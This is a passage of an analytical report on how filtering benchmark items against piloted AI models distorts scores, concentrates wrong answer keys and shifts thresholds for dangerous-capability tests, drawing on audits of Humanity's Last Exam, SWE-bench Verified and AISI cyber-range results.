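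Astra is ahead by either measure, but how much the Hard section exaggerates its lead depends on which models' failures the builders used to create that section. If they counted Gemini's failures but not Astra's, part of the gap would be an own-vote penalty on Gemini. Li recommends that builders publish the panel's members, their model lines and the exact rule, and state whether the graded answers are the same ones used in the panel's vote.

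## What does filtering remove from a test, and which faults does it concentrate?

A filter that drops solved items can distort a test even for a model with no ties to the panel. It removes items that test skills the piloted models already have, so the remaining items cover only part of the task. It also keeps almost every item with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers such an item correctly is marked wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* used such a filter, and experts who audited its answers disputed 15% to 29% of them, depending on the subject and the method. The audits and experiments in this section concern academic and coding tests, so applying their results to dangerous-capability tests is an inference.

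### Skills the panel already has

Bowman and Dahl warned in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that filtering a test against a model can remove coverage of skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered. Any model that makes mistakes could face a test containing only the questions it gets wrong, and its score would be a poor measure of how well it does the task.

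This matters for a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose a laboratory task has four steps, and builders write 100 items about each. The piloted model solves 90% of the items on steps 1 and 2, 50% on step 3 and 10% on step 4. If the builders keep only the items it fails, 140 of the 160 remaining items are about steps 3 and 4. The table shows how two later models would score.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full pool | Kept set | Completes all four steps |
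|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items kept | 10 | 10 | 50 | 90 | | | |
| Successor | 90% | 90% | 60% | 40% | 70% | 53% | 19% |
| Newcomer | 20% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 63% | 8% |

The last column assumes that success on one step does not affect success on the next. The kept-set scores assume that kept and dropped items on the same step are equally hard for these two models. The successor is more than twice as likely to complete the task, but the newcomer looks more dangerous on the kept set. The newcomer's weakness on step 1 barely affects its kept-set score, because only 10 of the kept items test that step.

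If every later model keeps its predecessors' skills, the steps that matter are the ones those predecessors could not do, and a test of those steps gives good warning. That assumption is reasonable for most successors from a large developer, but riskier for a specialised model or one whose developer removed hazardous material from its training data. Test builders can guard against the assumption failing by reporting a score for each step and keeping some items that the panel solved.

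### How wrong answer keys pile up

Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes 100 with wrong answer keys. The piloted model solves 80% of the 900 sound items and almost never gives the answer listed in a wrong key. It is therefore marked wrong on 180 sound items and nearly all of the 100 faulty ones. A filter that keeps only these failures leaves about 280 items, of which about 36% have wrong keys, up from 10% in the original pool.

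If e is the share of the pool with wrong keys and s is the share of sound items that the model solves, the share of wrong keys in the kept set is

e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − s))

| Sound items the model solves | Wrong keys in the kept set if the pool has 2% | Wrong keys in the kept set if the pool has 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 18% |
| 80% | 9% | 36% |
| 90% | 17% | 53% |
| 95% | 29% | 69% |

The problem grows as the piloted models improve, because fewer sound items remain to dilute the faulty ones.

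Wrong keys also limit later scores. A model that answered every question correctly would score 90% on the original pool but only 64% on the 280 kept items. If the builders set the warning threshold at 70%, even that model would not trigger it. A 50% threshold can be reached but is stricter than it looks, because a model would need 140 correct answers, or 78% of the sound items. A score well above 64% would suggest that the model had learned the answer key, including its mistakes.

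An expert baseline is safer if the experts answer the same 280 items, because the wrong answer keys lower their scores too. Specialists who can solve 60% of the sound items would score 39%, and so would an equally able model. But some wrong keys reflect a mistake that many specialists make. Specialists would match those keys more often than the model does, which would make the threshold too high.

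### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Phan and colleagues screened questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* with four models, including GPT-4o, and added two more for questions without images. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right. GPT-4o also marked the answers against the question writer's key. If the key was wrong, GPT-4o marked a model's correct answer as wrong, and the question moved on to human review.

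Contributors had good reasons to want their questions accepted, because the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and made anyone with an accepted question a co-author of the paper. The human reviewers had graduate degrees, but they did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The panel stopped roughly four in five of the 70,000-odd attempts. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, about 3,500 of the roughly 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have had one. This is only an illustration, because some attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

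### Audits of the answers

In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes its main finding that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the incentive behind the exam's construction. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the audit combined human review with AI analysis, and that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

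The organisers, Phan and colleagues, replied with their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers after several reviewers had looked at each question and its author had responded. When the organisers counted every question to which even one expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. So the dispute is largely about whether one expert's objection is enough to call an answer wrong.

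For the exam as a whole, the organisers had students from leading American universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions. They removed or revised questions with similar problems, then repeated the exercise on a new sample and found a disagreement rate of 15.4%, with a margin of error of about 5 points for a sample of 200. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, refers to a "noise ceiling" on scores and announces a regularly updated edition for researchers to use once models reach that ceiling.

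Phan and colleagues also argue that a literature search is the wrong check for some questions, because the answers come from contributors' own experiments. This is a fair point, and it applies more strongly to a test of practical know-how like SecureBio's. Wrong answers in the key of such a test are also harder to catch for the same reason.

The most thorough audit was *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), in which a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba examined all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and written solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable, and the in-house experts approved corrected versions of 1,143 (46%).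 They could not establish whether the other 689 (28%) were valid.

Some of the repairs counted in these figures changed only the written solution, which has no effect on scores, and the auditors often called a question uncertain because they lacked the expertise to settle it. The figures therefore do not mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong, and the change in models' scores is a better guide to how much the errors mattered. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on text-only questions for four of the seven models with published results. Its last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer the auditors corrected.

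| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Corrected items, original | Corrected items, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

GPT-5.2 gained 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on the corrected items. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the corrected items make up about 26% of the text-only exam. The other models' results imply a share between 24% and 29%. The models' ranking stayed the same, but none would have reached a 45% threshold on the original exam, while two would have on the corrected one.

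All seven models also did better on the corrected items than on the repaired exam as a whole, although Gemini's margin was less than a point. This fits how the filter works, since a fairly easy question with a wrong key can pass the filter even if models would have solved it with the right key. But the repairs themselves could also explain the difference. Models suggested some of them, which may have pulled the corrected answers towards what models tend to say, and clearer wording may have made some questions easier. Experts had the final say, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

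### A filter that drops only what everyone solves

Test builders have a good reason to drop easy items, as Bowman and Dahl acknowledge. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a milder filter designed to save computing time. It uses seven open models from different organisations and removes three kinds of item:

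- Easy items, which all seven models solve with more than 80% confidence. The filter keeps a random tenth of these.
- Probably contaminated items, which all seven solve with the same confidence when they see only the answer options and not the question.
- Near-duplicates. Software groups items with very similar text, and the filter drops half of each group at random.

The filter shrank ARC, a set of school science questions, by 69%, MMLU by 43%, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, by 34%. The ranking of 29 models hardly changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after filtering was between 0.95 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. Part of this stability is guaranteed, because an item that all seven panel models solve adds the same amount to each of their scores, and removing it cannot change their order.

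Scores changed much more than rankings. On ARC, the strongest model fell from 93.9% to 83.0%, while a weaker one fell from 73.8% to 53.1%, so no fixed correction to a threshold would work for both models.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 73% of MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. Professional law grew from 11% of the test to 17%. Computer security lost 46% of its questions and virology 23%, so a combined score for these two subjects would give virology more weight than before.

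Keeping the random tenth of easy items takes little extra testing and helps protect against lost coverage. An evaluator could count each of these items ten times to estimate how a model would have done on all the easy ones, and would notice if a new model failed the items that were kept.

The SMART paper concedes that its filter may increase the share of wrong keys. If 5% of MMLU's keys were wrong and the filter removed none of those items, the share would rise to about 9%. The increase is much smaller than in the example with 280 items because the filter removes less than half of the test.

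### Reviewing failures before keeping them

Defenders of piloting can reply that it exposes faults as well as concentrating them, and OpenAI's audit of the coding test SWE-bench Verified supports them. Progress on the test had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI used models' failures to choose which tasks to audit, selecting the 27.6% that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set, had faulty checks that rejected working solutions.

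Without the audit, keeping only the tasks that models often failed would have raised the share of broken tasks from 16% to 59%. This estimate uses the same figures and assumes that the tasks models usually solved were sound.

OpenAI adapted the original SWE-bench coding test for its safety work under the Preparedness Framework, according to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, and warns that such flaws can distort the case for a model's safety.

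Whether piloting helps or hurts therefore depends on how well people review the failures before keeping them. In the example with 280 items, reviewers would have to find 80 of the 100 wrong keys to bring their share back to the original 10%. In general, the proportion they must catch equals the proportion of sound items that the model solved. Reviewers with five minutes per question are unlikely to catch that many in a specialist subject.

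Models can help reviewers decide which questions to check first. The SMART team found that all the leading models got about 1.4% of MMLU questions wrong with high confidence. When the team checked these questions by hand, nearly half had correct answer keys. Deleting them all automatically would have removed many of the sound questions that are hardest for current models. Builders should have experts repair faulty questions where possible, then pilot the repaired versions, because some will turn out to be easy.

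Reviewing only the items that models fail also misses wrong answer keys that models happen to match, which make a model look more capable than it is. Zhai and colleagues had specialists screen every question and did not treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was right. Builders who cannot have every question screened could have experts check a random sample of the items that models solved.

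## Do thresholds set during piloting hold for later models?

A threshold set during piloting usually needs adjusting before it means the same thing for later models. Filtering items changes the mix, so a pass mark chosen for the whole pool becomes stricter or more lenient on the items that remain. Test builders can correct much of this shift if they record which items they dropped. The problem is harder when every piloted model fails, because the results then don't show how much better a later model must be to succeed. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary benchmarks (the exceptions are hacking tests from 2026), so applying it to dangerous-capability tests is an inference.

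### Fixed scores, expert baselines and descriptions

Builders can set a threshold at a fixed score, such as 65% correct, or at the expert baseline. They can also recalculate either kind for the questions kept after piloting, much as Beam's developers gave an expert baseline for the subset of virology questions they used.

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking has no set score, so changing the test items affects it less. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an exploit-writing test but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws, according to noze's blog article *GPT-6 Astra*. A fixed threshold of 50% would have given opposite verdicts on the two versions, whereas OpenAI could also draw on other evidence. But outsiders cannot check such a decision against a number.

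### A fixed score on a harder mix of items

An invented pool has 1,000 items, all with a discrimination of 1. Half have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 2 on the ability scale of item response theory. The pilot model has ability 0, so it solves 50% of the easier items and 12% of the harder ones. The builders run it once and keep the items it fails, about 250 easier and 440 harder ones.

A later model with ability 2 solves 88% of the easier items and 50% of the harder ones. It scores 69% on the pool but 64% on the kept set. If the builders carry over a threshold of 65%, this model falls below it only because of the filter. The table shows the same comparison for other later models.

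| Ability of the later model | Score on the pool | Score on the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 64% |
| 3 | 84% | 81% |
| 4 | 93% | 92% |

A model needs an ability of about 1.78 to score 65% on the pool, but about 2.06 to score 65% on the kept set. The builders could offset this difference by lowering the threshold to 59%, the score a model with ability 1.78 would get on the kept set. That works only if the response formula fits later models as well as it fits the pilot model.

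A shift of five points matters only for models near the threshold, but stricter filters cause larger shifts. If the builders kept only items that the pilot model failed four times in a row, the later model with ability 2 would score 54%. Keeping the items that the pilot model solves has the opposite effect. A model would then need an ability of only 1.04 to reach 65%, so the test would flag models too early.

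### An expert baseline when people and models differ

Resetting an expert baseline on the kept set works well if people and models find the same items hard. Suppose a model and a group of specialists both score 80% on the same half of the items and 40% on the rest, so they tie at 60% on the full pool. If the builders keep only the items the model fails, both score 50% on a fresh attempt and still tie.

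The tie breaks if the model and the specialists have different strengths. In another pool of 1,000 items, the model scores 80% and the specialists 40% on one half, and the scores are reversed on the other half. Both still score 60% overall. One pilot run leaves 100 failures from the half that suits the model and 300 from the half that suits the specialists.

| Items in the test | Model on a fresh run | Specialists |
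|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 60% | 60% |
| Only items the model failed | 50% | 70% |
| Only items the model solved | 67% | 53% |

Testing the specialists again makes the error worse in this case. It raises the baseline from 60% to 70%, so the model appears to be 20 points below expert level instead of 10.

In the last row, the panel has only one model, and the builders drop items that no model solves. A model equal to the specialists then appears 13 points ahead of them, which could lead its developer to impose unnecessary safeguards. If the panel had four such models and each attempt were an independent draw, few items would go unsolved, and the model would score 61% to the specialists' 59%. But if the four models tended to miss the same items, the gap could be much larger.

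Some evidence suggests that people and models differ in this way. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of simple tasks, four people attempted each of 315 candidate questions. They were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). On the questions kept for the exam, 18 models were instead most accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (98%) and least accurate on questions about images (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

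The people and the models answered different sets of questions, and the builders wrote all of them to make models fail, so only the order of the categories is comparable. The tasks also need no expertise. Specialists and models might agree more about what is hard in virology, but that isn't a safe assumption when choosing a threshold.

The exam also shows how selection can inflate a human baseline. The builders kept a question only if at least three of the four people solved it. Human accuracy was 80.3% on all the candidate questions and 90.8% on the questions kept, but the second figure comes from the same answers that the builders used for selection. A Beta distribution fitted to the published counts suggests that new people would score about 85% on the questions kept, so more than half of the apparent increase would be luck.

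A difference of a few percentage points in the human baseline can decide which models count as matching people. Two of the 18 models in the main results, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 87.1% and 85.7%. Both would be below a human baseline of 90.8% and above one of 85%. This comparison is approximate because the people answered only the original version of each question, while the models also answered variants. But the models did about equally well on both.

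### Later scores on two filtered exams

Writers began *Humanity's First Exam* in May 2026 with a panel of five models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept a question if the panel made at least one error in 20 attempts, four per model. They then produced variants of each question, for instance by changing names or rearranging an image, and kept a variant only if a panel of seven models made at least one error in 28 attempts. After a human check and an audit, 136 families of four questions remained, or 544 questions in all.

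Requiring at least one error in 20 attempts is lenient. If every panel model solves an item 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 attempts succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the item passes the filter 64% of the time. The next table compares this rule with a strict one that requires five models to fail on a single attempt each.

| Each model's chance of solving the item | Passes if there is one error in 20 attempts | Passes if all five models fail once |
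|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | Almost never |
| 95% | 64% | Almost never |
| 50% | Almost always | 3% |
| 10% | Almost always | 59% |

The panel models' scores on the finished exam fit this arithmetic. On fresh runs, GPT-5.5 scored 84.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 64.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.0%. By November, the top five newer models scored between 96% and 98%. If a builder had set the threshold at 90%, more than five points above the best panel score, 12 of the 18 newer models would have crossed it within about half a year of when the first questions were written.

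These results cannot show whether relatives of the panel models were at a disadvantage, because all 18 newer models came from the three companies whose models were on the panel. Only one of the seven panel models in the later round was from OpenAI, and OpenAI's models ranked first and second. They may have been penalized less, or they may have been better models. Newer models also had some influence on the final selection, because the builders used evaluated models' outputs in the audit and when choosing which variant to drop from each family.

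Stricter scoring restores some headroom. Under the exam's main measure, a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best scored 92.4%. The measure also widens small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts but by 29.4 on the strict measure.

This kind of scoring suits a task that has to work every time, but it fits a dangerous-capability threshold less well if an attacker can retry until an answer works. With four attempts per question, the top five models solved 97% to 98% of the questions at least once, which leaves almost no room for higher scores.

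*Humanity's Last Exam* used a much stricter filter, which left far more room for improvement. Leading models' scores still rose from below 10% at launch to about 40% a year later, even though errors in the answer key lowered them.

Progress on one filtered exam may be a poor measure of a different danger. noze reports that GPT-6 Astra ranked last among the models compared on *Humanity's Last Exam* with tools, although OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking. An evaluator who used its exam score to estimate how close it was to a hacking threshold would have been badly wrong.

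### When every earlier model fails

Results can change abruptly from one model to the next, as they did on Zero Energy, the UK's hardest cyber range. AISI built the range without planting a way in. Constantin reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

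A setup error gave the models extra starting access, which made the network somewhat easier to break into than AISI intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access, the error cannot explain why it failed and its successors succeeded. The error makes the result weaker evidence about networks without that flaw. The range also had no active defenders.

Zero Energy is one simulated network rather than a filtered set of items, but it illustrates the weakness of keeping only items that current models fail. A builder who had piloted the range on GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded 0%, a score that could come from a model that lacked only one necessary skill or from one that could not get started.

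Part of the explanation may be that an attack requires many steps. If the steps are independent and a model has one try at each, its chance of completing the chain is the product of its success rates on the individual steps. With 32 steps, a model that succeeds at each one 85% of the time completes the chain about 0.6% of the time. At 94% per step, the figure is 14%, and at 99% it is 72%. Real agents can go back and try another route, so these figures only illustrate how modest gains on each step can produce a jump in the completion rate.

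Irregular found modest progress of this kind on separate hacking challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol had already averaged 94% in simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. Sol scored 85% and Astra 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, and they scored 51% and 52% in evading detection. These challenges differ from the steps of Zero Energy, but Sol's scores on them were a better hint that it was close than its complete failure on the range was.

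A small number of attempts adds uncertainty. At the usual 95% confidence level, twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%, and twelve successes in a row with a rate as low as 78%. Even if the true rates were at those limits, the change from twelve failures to twelve successes would be very large.

Results between the extremes are more informative. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that on The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range with 32 steps, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, so evaluators could see the model getting closer to reliable success. When every attempt succeeds, evaluators can compare time and cost instead. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429, a difference their perfect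 success rates don't show.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to estimate how far apart models are in capability when they all score zero on a test. It uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a shared scale. The formula resembles the one from item response theory, except that each benchmark has a single difficulty and slope. If two models both score 0% on a hard benchmark, their results on easier ones can still show which is more capable. Ho and colleagues' example is the original GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on a set of research-level mathematics problems despite a large difference in ability.

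Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. For a dangerous-capability test, that error would make the threshold look further away than it is. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, but GPT-6 Astra would rank very differently on *Humanity's Last Exam* and Zero Energy.

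### Predicting new models from old ones

Test builders might use older models' results on a full test to pick a small subset of items and predict a new model's full score from it. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of doing this on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models per benchmark. They predicted the new models' scores from their answers to only 50 items, then compared the predictions with the actual scores.

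When they first drew the old and new models at random from the same collection, most methods beat the plain average of a random sample. They then repeated the experiment with the weaker half of the models as the old ones and the top 30% as the new ones, which is closer to how evaluators use a dangerous-capability test. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

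| Method | Old and new models from the same mix | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with a regression on old models' scores | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Items and weights chosen by a Lasso regression | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| GP-IRT, which combines item response theory with representative items | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW, a random sample with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

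The regressions failed because they were fitted to the relationship between weaker models' sample scores and full scores, which did not hold for stronger models. With 200 items instead of 50, the random average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the first regression was still off by 11.1. An error that large, more than twice the five-point shift in the fixed-score example, would make a threshold close to useless for most purposes.

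The result is a reason to test the curve that Rivera and colleagues use to convert short-test scores into full-test scores. Their method is different, so its error might be smaller, but builders would need to try it on newer, stronger models before setting a threshold on the converted score.

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) uses the old models' results to predict how the new model would do on each item, then corrects the prediction using the sampled items. For example, a model might solve 60% of 50 items drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. If the predictions average 55% on those 50 items and 52% on the other 950, the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The method therefore lowers the 60% estimate by 95% of the three-point difference, to about 57%.

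The random sample protects this method from a bad prediction. If the old models predict the new model poorly, the correction adds little, but the estimate is still based on the new model's answers to randomly chosen items. The benefit was modest with stronger new models, and it almost vanished with 200 items.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the old ones. They counted how often two models were both right or both wrong, then adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. For example, two models that each solve 80% of items would agree on 68% of them if their errors were unrelated. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and complete agreement. Most methods made larger errors on less similar models, while the random average did about equally well on all of them. Evaluators could treat a new model's low similarity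 to the panel as a warning sign.

*BayesAME* (2026) disputes the view that random selection is about as good as careful selection. It reports clear advantages for carefully chosen subsets when researchers use detailed scores, varied reference models and many subset sizes. The need for varied reference models is hard to meet in dangerous-capability tests, because builders have no results from models more capable than today's. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also draws its reference models from across the full range of scores. That is a sensible way to compare selection methods, but it does not test the case in which every new model is stronger than every old one.

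### Measuring the gap between people and models over time

A threshold tied to human performance depends on a gap that can close or reverse as models improve. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a measure called AdvScore to track it. They fit item response theory to answers from people and models together, then estimate the chance that a typical skilled person and a typical skilled model would each solve a question. The score for one question is

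(human chance − model chance) × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

Here κ (kappa) rises from 0 towards 1 as the question gets better at separating stronger from weaker test-takers. δ (delta) measures how much the estimated chances of success vary among the most skilled people, which the researchers treat as a sign of ambiguity. If people have an 80% chance of success and models 60%, with κ at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, the score is 0.35. A negative score means models do better than people.

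Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of questions meant to be hard for models, using 9,347 human responses and ten models, with newer models added each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe was the hardest set for models relative to people in 2020, but its score fell sharply to 0.13. Bamboogle and FM2 had negative scores from 2022 on. A threshold set at human performance would have been out of date on both within a few years.

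AdvQA, the researchers' own question set, had the highest AdvScore in 2024 (0.31) and declined least. The researchers had rewarded its writers for questions with high AdvScores, so some of that lead may come from choosing and judging questions with the same measure. The gap would be more convincing if it also appeared with new people and new models.

AdvScore is also limited for setting thresholds because it gives each question a single difficulty for both people and models. If the typical skilled person has a higher estimated ability than the typical skilled model, the formula predicts that people will do better on every question that strong test-takers are more likely than weak ones to answer correctly. It therefore cannot represent the pool in which models excel on one half and specialists on the other. AdvScore can show that an overall gap is closing, but builders would need separate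 human and model results on each item to see how a filter had created or hidden that gap.

### Recovering the score on the original pool

Builders can sometimes work backwards from the kept set. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe how in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (2023). They sort items into bands of similar difficulty, measure a model's accuracy in each band, and weight each band by its share of the original pool:

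score on the pool = sum over all bands of (band's share of the pool × accuracy in that band)

In the fixed-score example, the later model solves 88% of the easier items and 50% of the harder ones. The kept set contains too many harder items, but the pool was split evenly between the two kinds. Weighting the two rates equally gives 69%, the model's score on the unfiltered pool. Builders can then keep the original threshold of 65%.

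The calculation is exact only if the kept items in each band are typical of all the pool's items in that band. Removing easy items at random meets this condition, but removing the ones a particular model solved may not, because the remaining items could share a feature that makes them hard for that model and related ones. The corrected scores for those models would then still be too low.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the method on three collections of images. They sorted the images into five bands of difficulty, measured by the average error of many earlier classifiers, and built test sets with additional hard images. The table shows results for a simple neural network on pictures of clothing. The researchers trained a separate copy of the network for each row, so the actual scores differ.

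| How they built the harder set | Score on the harder set | Recovered score | Actual score on the original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half random images, half the hardest | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| The same, with equal numbers of each type of clothing among the hardest | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |
| Extra hard images, with many of the easiest removed | 53.5% | 69.7% | 69.9% |

The correction removed nearly all of the error in the first and last rows. It overshot by almost four points in the middle row because balancing the types of clothing changed which images were in each band. A dangerous-capability test could have the same problem if its builders filtered for difficulty and then rebalanced the topics.

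The method also needs items in every band. If the filter removes all the easy items, the builders have no easy-item results to give extra weight. A few remaining easy items may not be enough. If ten of them represent half the pool and a model solves about 88% of them, chance variation in those ten alone adds a standard error of about five points to the corrected score, as much as the shift the method is supposed to remove.

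Mehrbakhsh and colleagues say that the models used to estimate item difficulty should predate the adversarial changes to a benchmark. A single pilot run is also too noisy for estimating difficulty. If different items are hard for a later model, the old difficulty bands will group together items on which its accuracy varies widely.

The expert-baseline example shows how the correction can fail even with good data. The model and the specialists together average 60% on every item, because each is strong where the other is weak. A difficulty measure that combined their results would put the whole pool in one band, and reweighting would leave the misleading scores of 50% and 70% unchanged. Builders could restore the tie at 60% by sorting the items by whether the model or the specialists find them harder, but only if they had measured both on the pool before filtering it.

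## Do separate development and audit items remove the bias?

Test builders can keep filtering from distorting scores by randomly setting some items aside before any model tries them. They then pilot and revise only the remaining items and grade finished models on the ones set aside, so no model's answers influence which items count. This makes the test shorter and the score less precise. Most existing private test sets are meant to keep developers from training on the answers, and they do not remove selection bias if the builders filtered the items first. Most of the examples come from ordinary benchmarks, so applying them to dangerous-capability tests is an inference.

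### Splitting the pool before piloting

Suppose virologists write 400 items. The design has four steps:

1. Experts check and finish all 400 items without running a model on any of them.
2. Someone draws 150 items at random. These are the *audit items*, and nobody runs a model on them until a finished model is ready for grading.
3. The builders pilot the other 250, the *development items*, on any models they like, and drop or rewrite them as they see fit.
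4. Evaluators grade finished models on the audit items only.

Each item has the same 150-in-400 chance of becoming an audit item, whether or not a given model would solve it. Averaged over all possible draws, a model's score on the audit items therefore equals its score on the whole pool, whether the model was piloted, is related to a piloted model, or is unrelated. If the builders drop the development items that a model solves in one run, they can run it again on the audit items and the remaining development items. The gap between the two new scores shows how much the filter lowered the model's development score. In the evenly spread pool described earlier, the gap would be about 17 points.

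Builders can split the items separately within each topic, so that the audit items cover the whole task. They should also keep related items together, because rewriting one after a pilot may affect how they treat the others. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), a study of how to choose between AI models at different prices, took both precautions with LAB-Bench's biology questions. It picked 60 questions from each of three subsets and assigned 20 to development and 40 to the held-out part, using a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. It kept questions together where the dataset recorded a shared source. LAB-Bench is public, so this split does not protect against contamination.

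The next table shows how precision depends on the number of audit items for a model that scores 50%.

| Audit items | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ±13.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 |
| 150 | 4.1 points | ±8.0 |
| 250 | 3.2 points | ±6.2 |
| 400 | 2.5 points | ±4.9 |

This loss of precision can outweigh the bias. The 150 audit items give a more accurate score than a filtered 250-item test only if the filter shifts scores by more than about 2.6 points. The 1.2 points that panel members lost on fresh answers in Li's coding experiment would not justify the split, but the five-point shift in the fixed-score example would. Unlike bias, random error has a known size that evaluators can report.

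### Splitting after the filter

*Humanity's First Exam* has 112 public prompts and 432 private ones, but its builders split them only after filtering. To choose the public prompts, they estimated each prompt's difficulty and discrimination from 84,864 graded answers, grouped the original questions by category and difficulty, and took the 20% of each group that best distinguished between the models. They then added the variants of each selected question.

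Keeping 432 of the 544 prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it cannot undo the filter, because all 544 had already passed it. If builders dropped the items a model solves from the evenly spread pool and only then split it, the model's scores on both halves would be about 17 points too low, so comparing the halves would not reveal the bias.

This split has a weakness even as a check for leaks, because the public prompts separate models unusually well. A strong model might do better on them than on the private prompts without having seen either set.

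Splitting the items earlier would not have removed all the selection bias. The builders based their categories on social-media posts showing models making elementary mistakes, so models' failures shaped the pool before anyone wrote an item. Writers of a dangerous-capability test can introduce the same bias if they know from experience which questions current models get wrong.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of when an AI agent should consult a stronger model, split its tasks before filtering them, which is the safer order. It divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, into 39 for development and 50 for the final test. It then removed the development tasks that neither of two models had ever solved, and trained on 27 of the 39. It left the final test unchanged, including 15 tasks that neither model had solved.

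The development tasks were therefore easier than the test, and a system tuned on them might ask for help too often during the test. A threshold chosen on filtered development items would have a similar problem. Builders should set the threshold before piloting or base it on experts' scores on the audit items.

### What existing held-out sets protect against

METR (2024) published example guidelines for measuring autonomous abilities that separate development tasks from test tasks. Evaluators use the development tasks to improve the model's prompts, tools and training, and then score it on the test tasks. If the model scores much higher on the development tasks, the evaluators may have fitted their methods too closely to them. The split protects against this overfitting but does not directly affect how builders choose the test tasks. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using this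 split when it wrote the guidelines.

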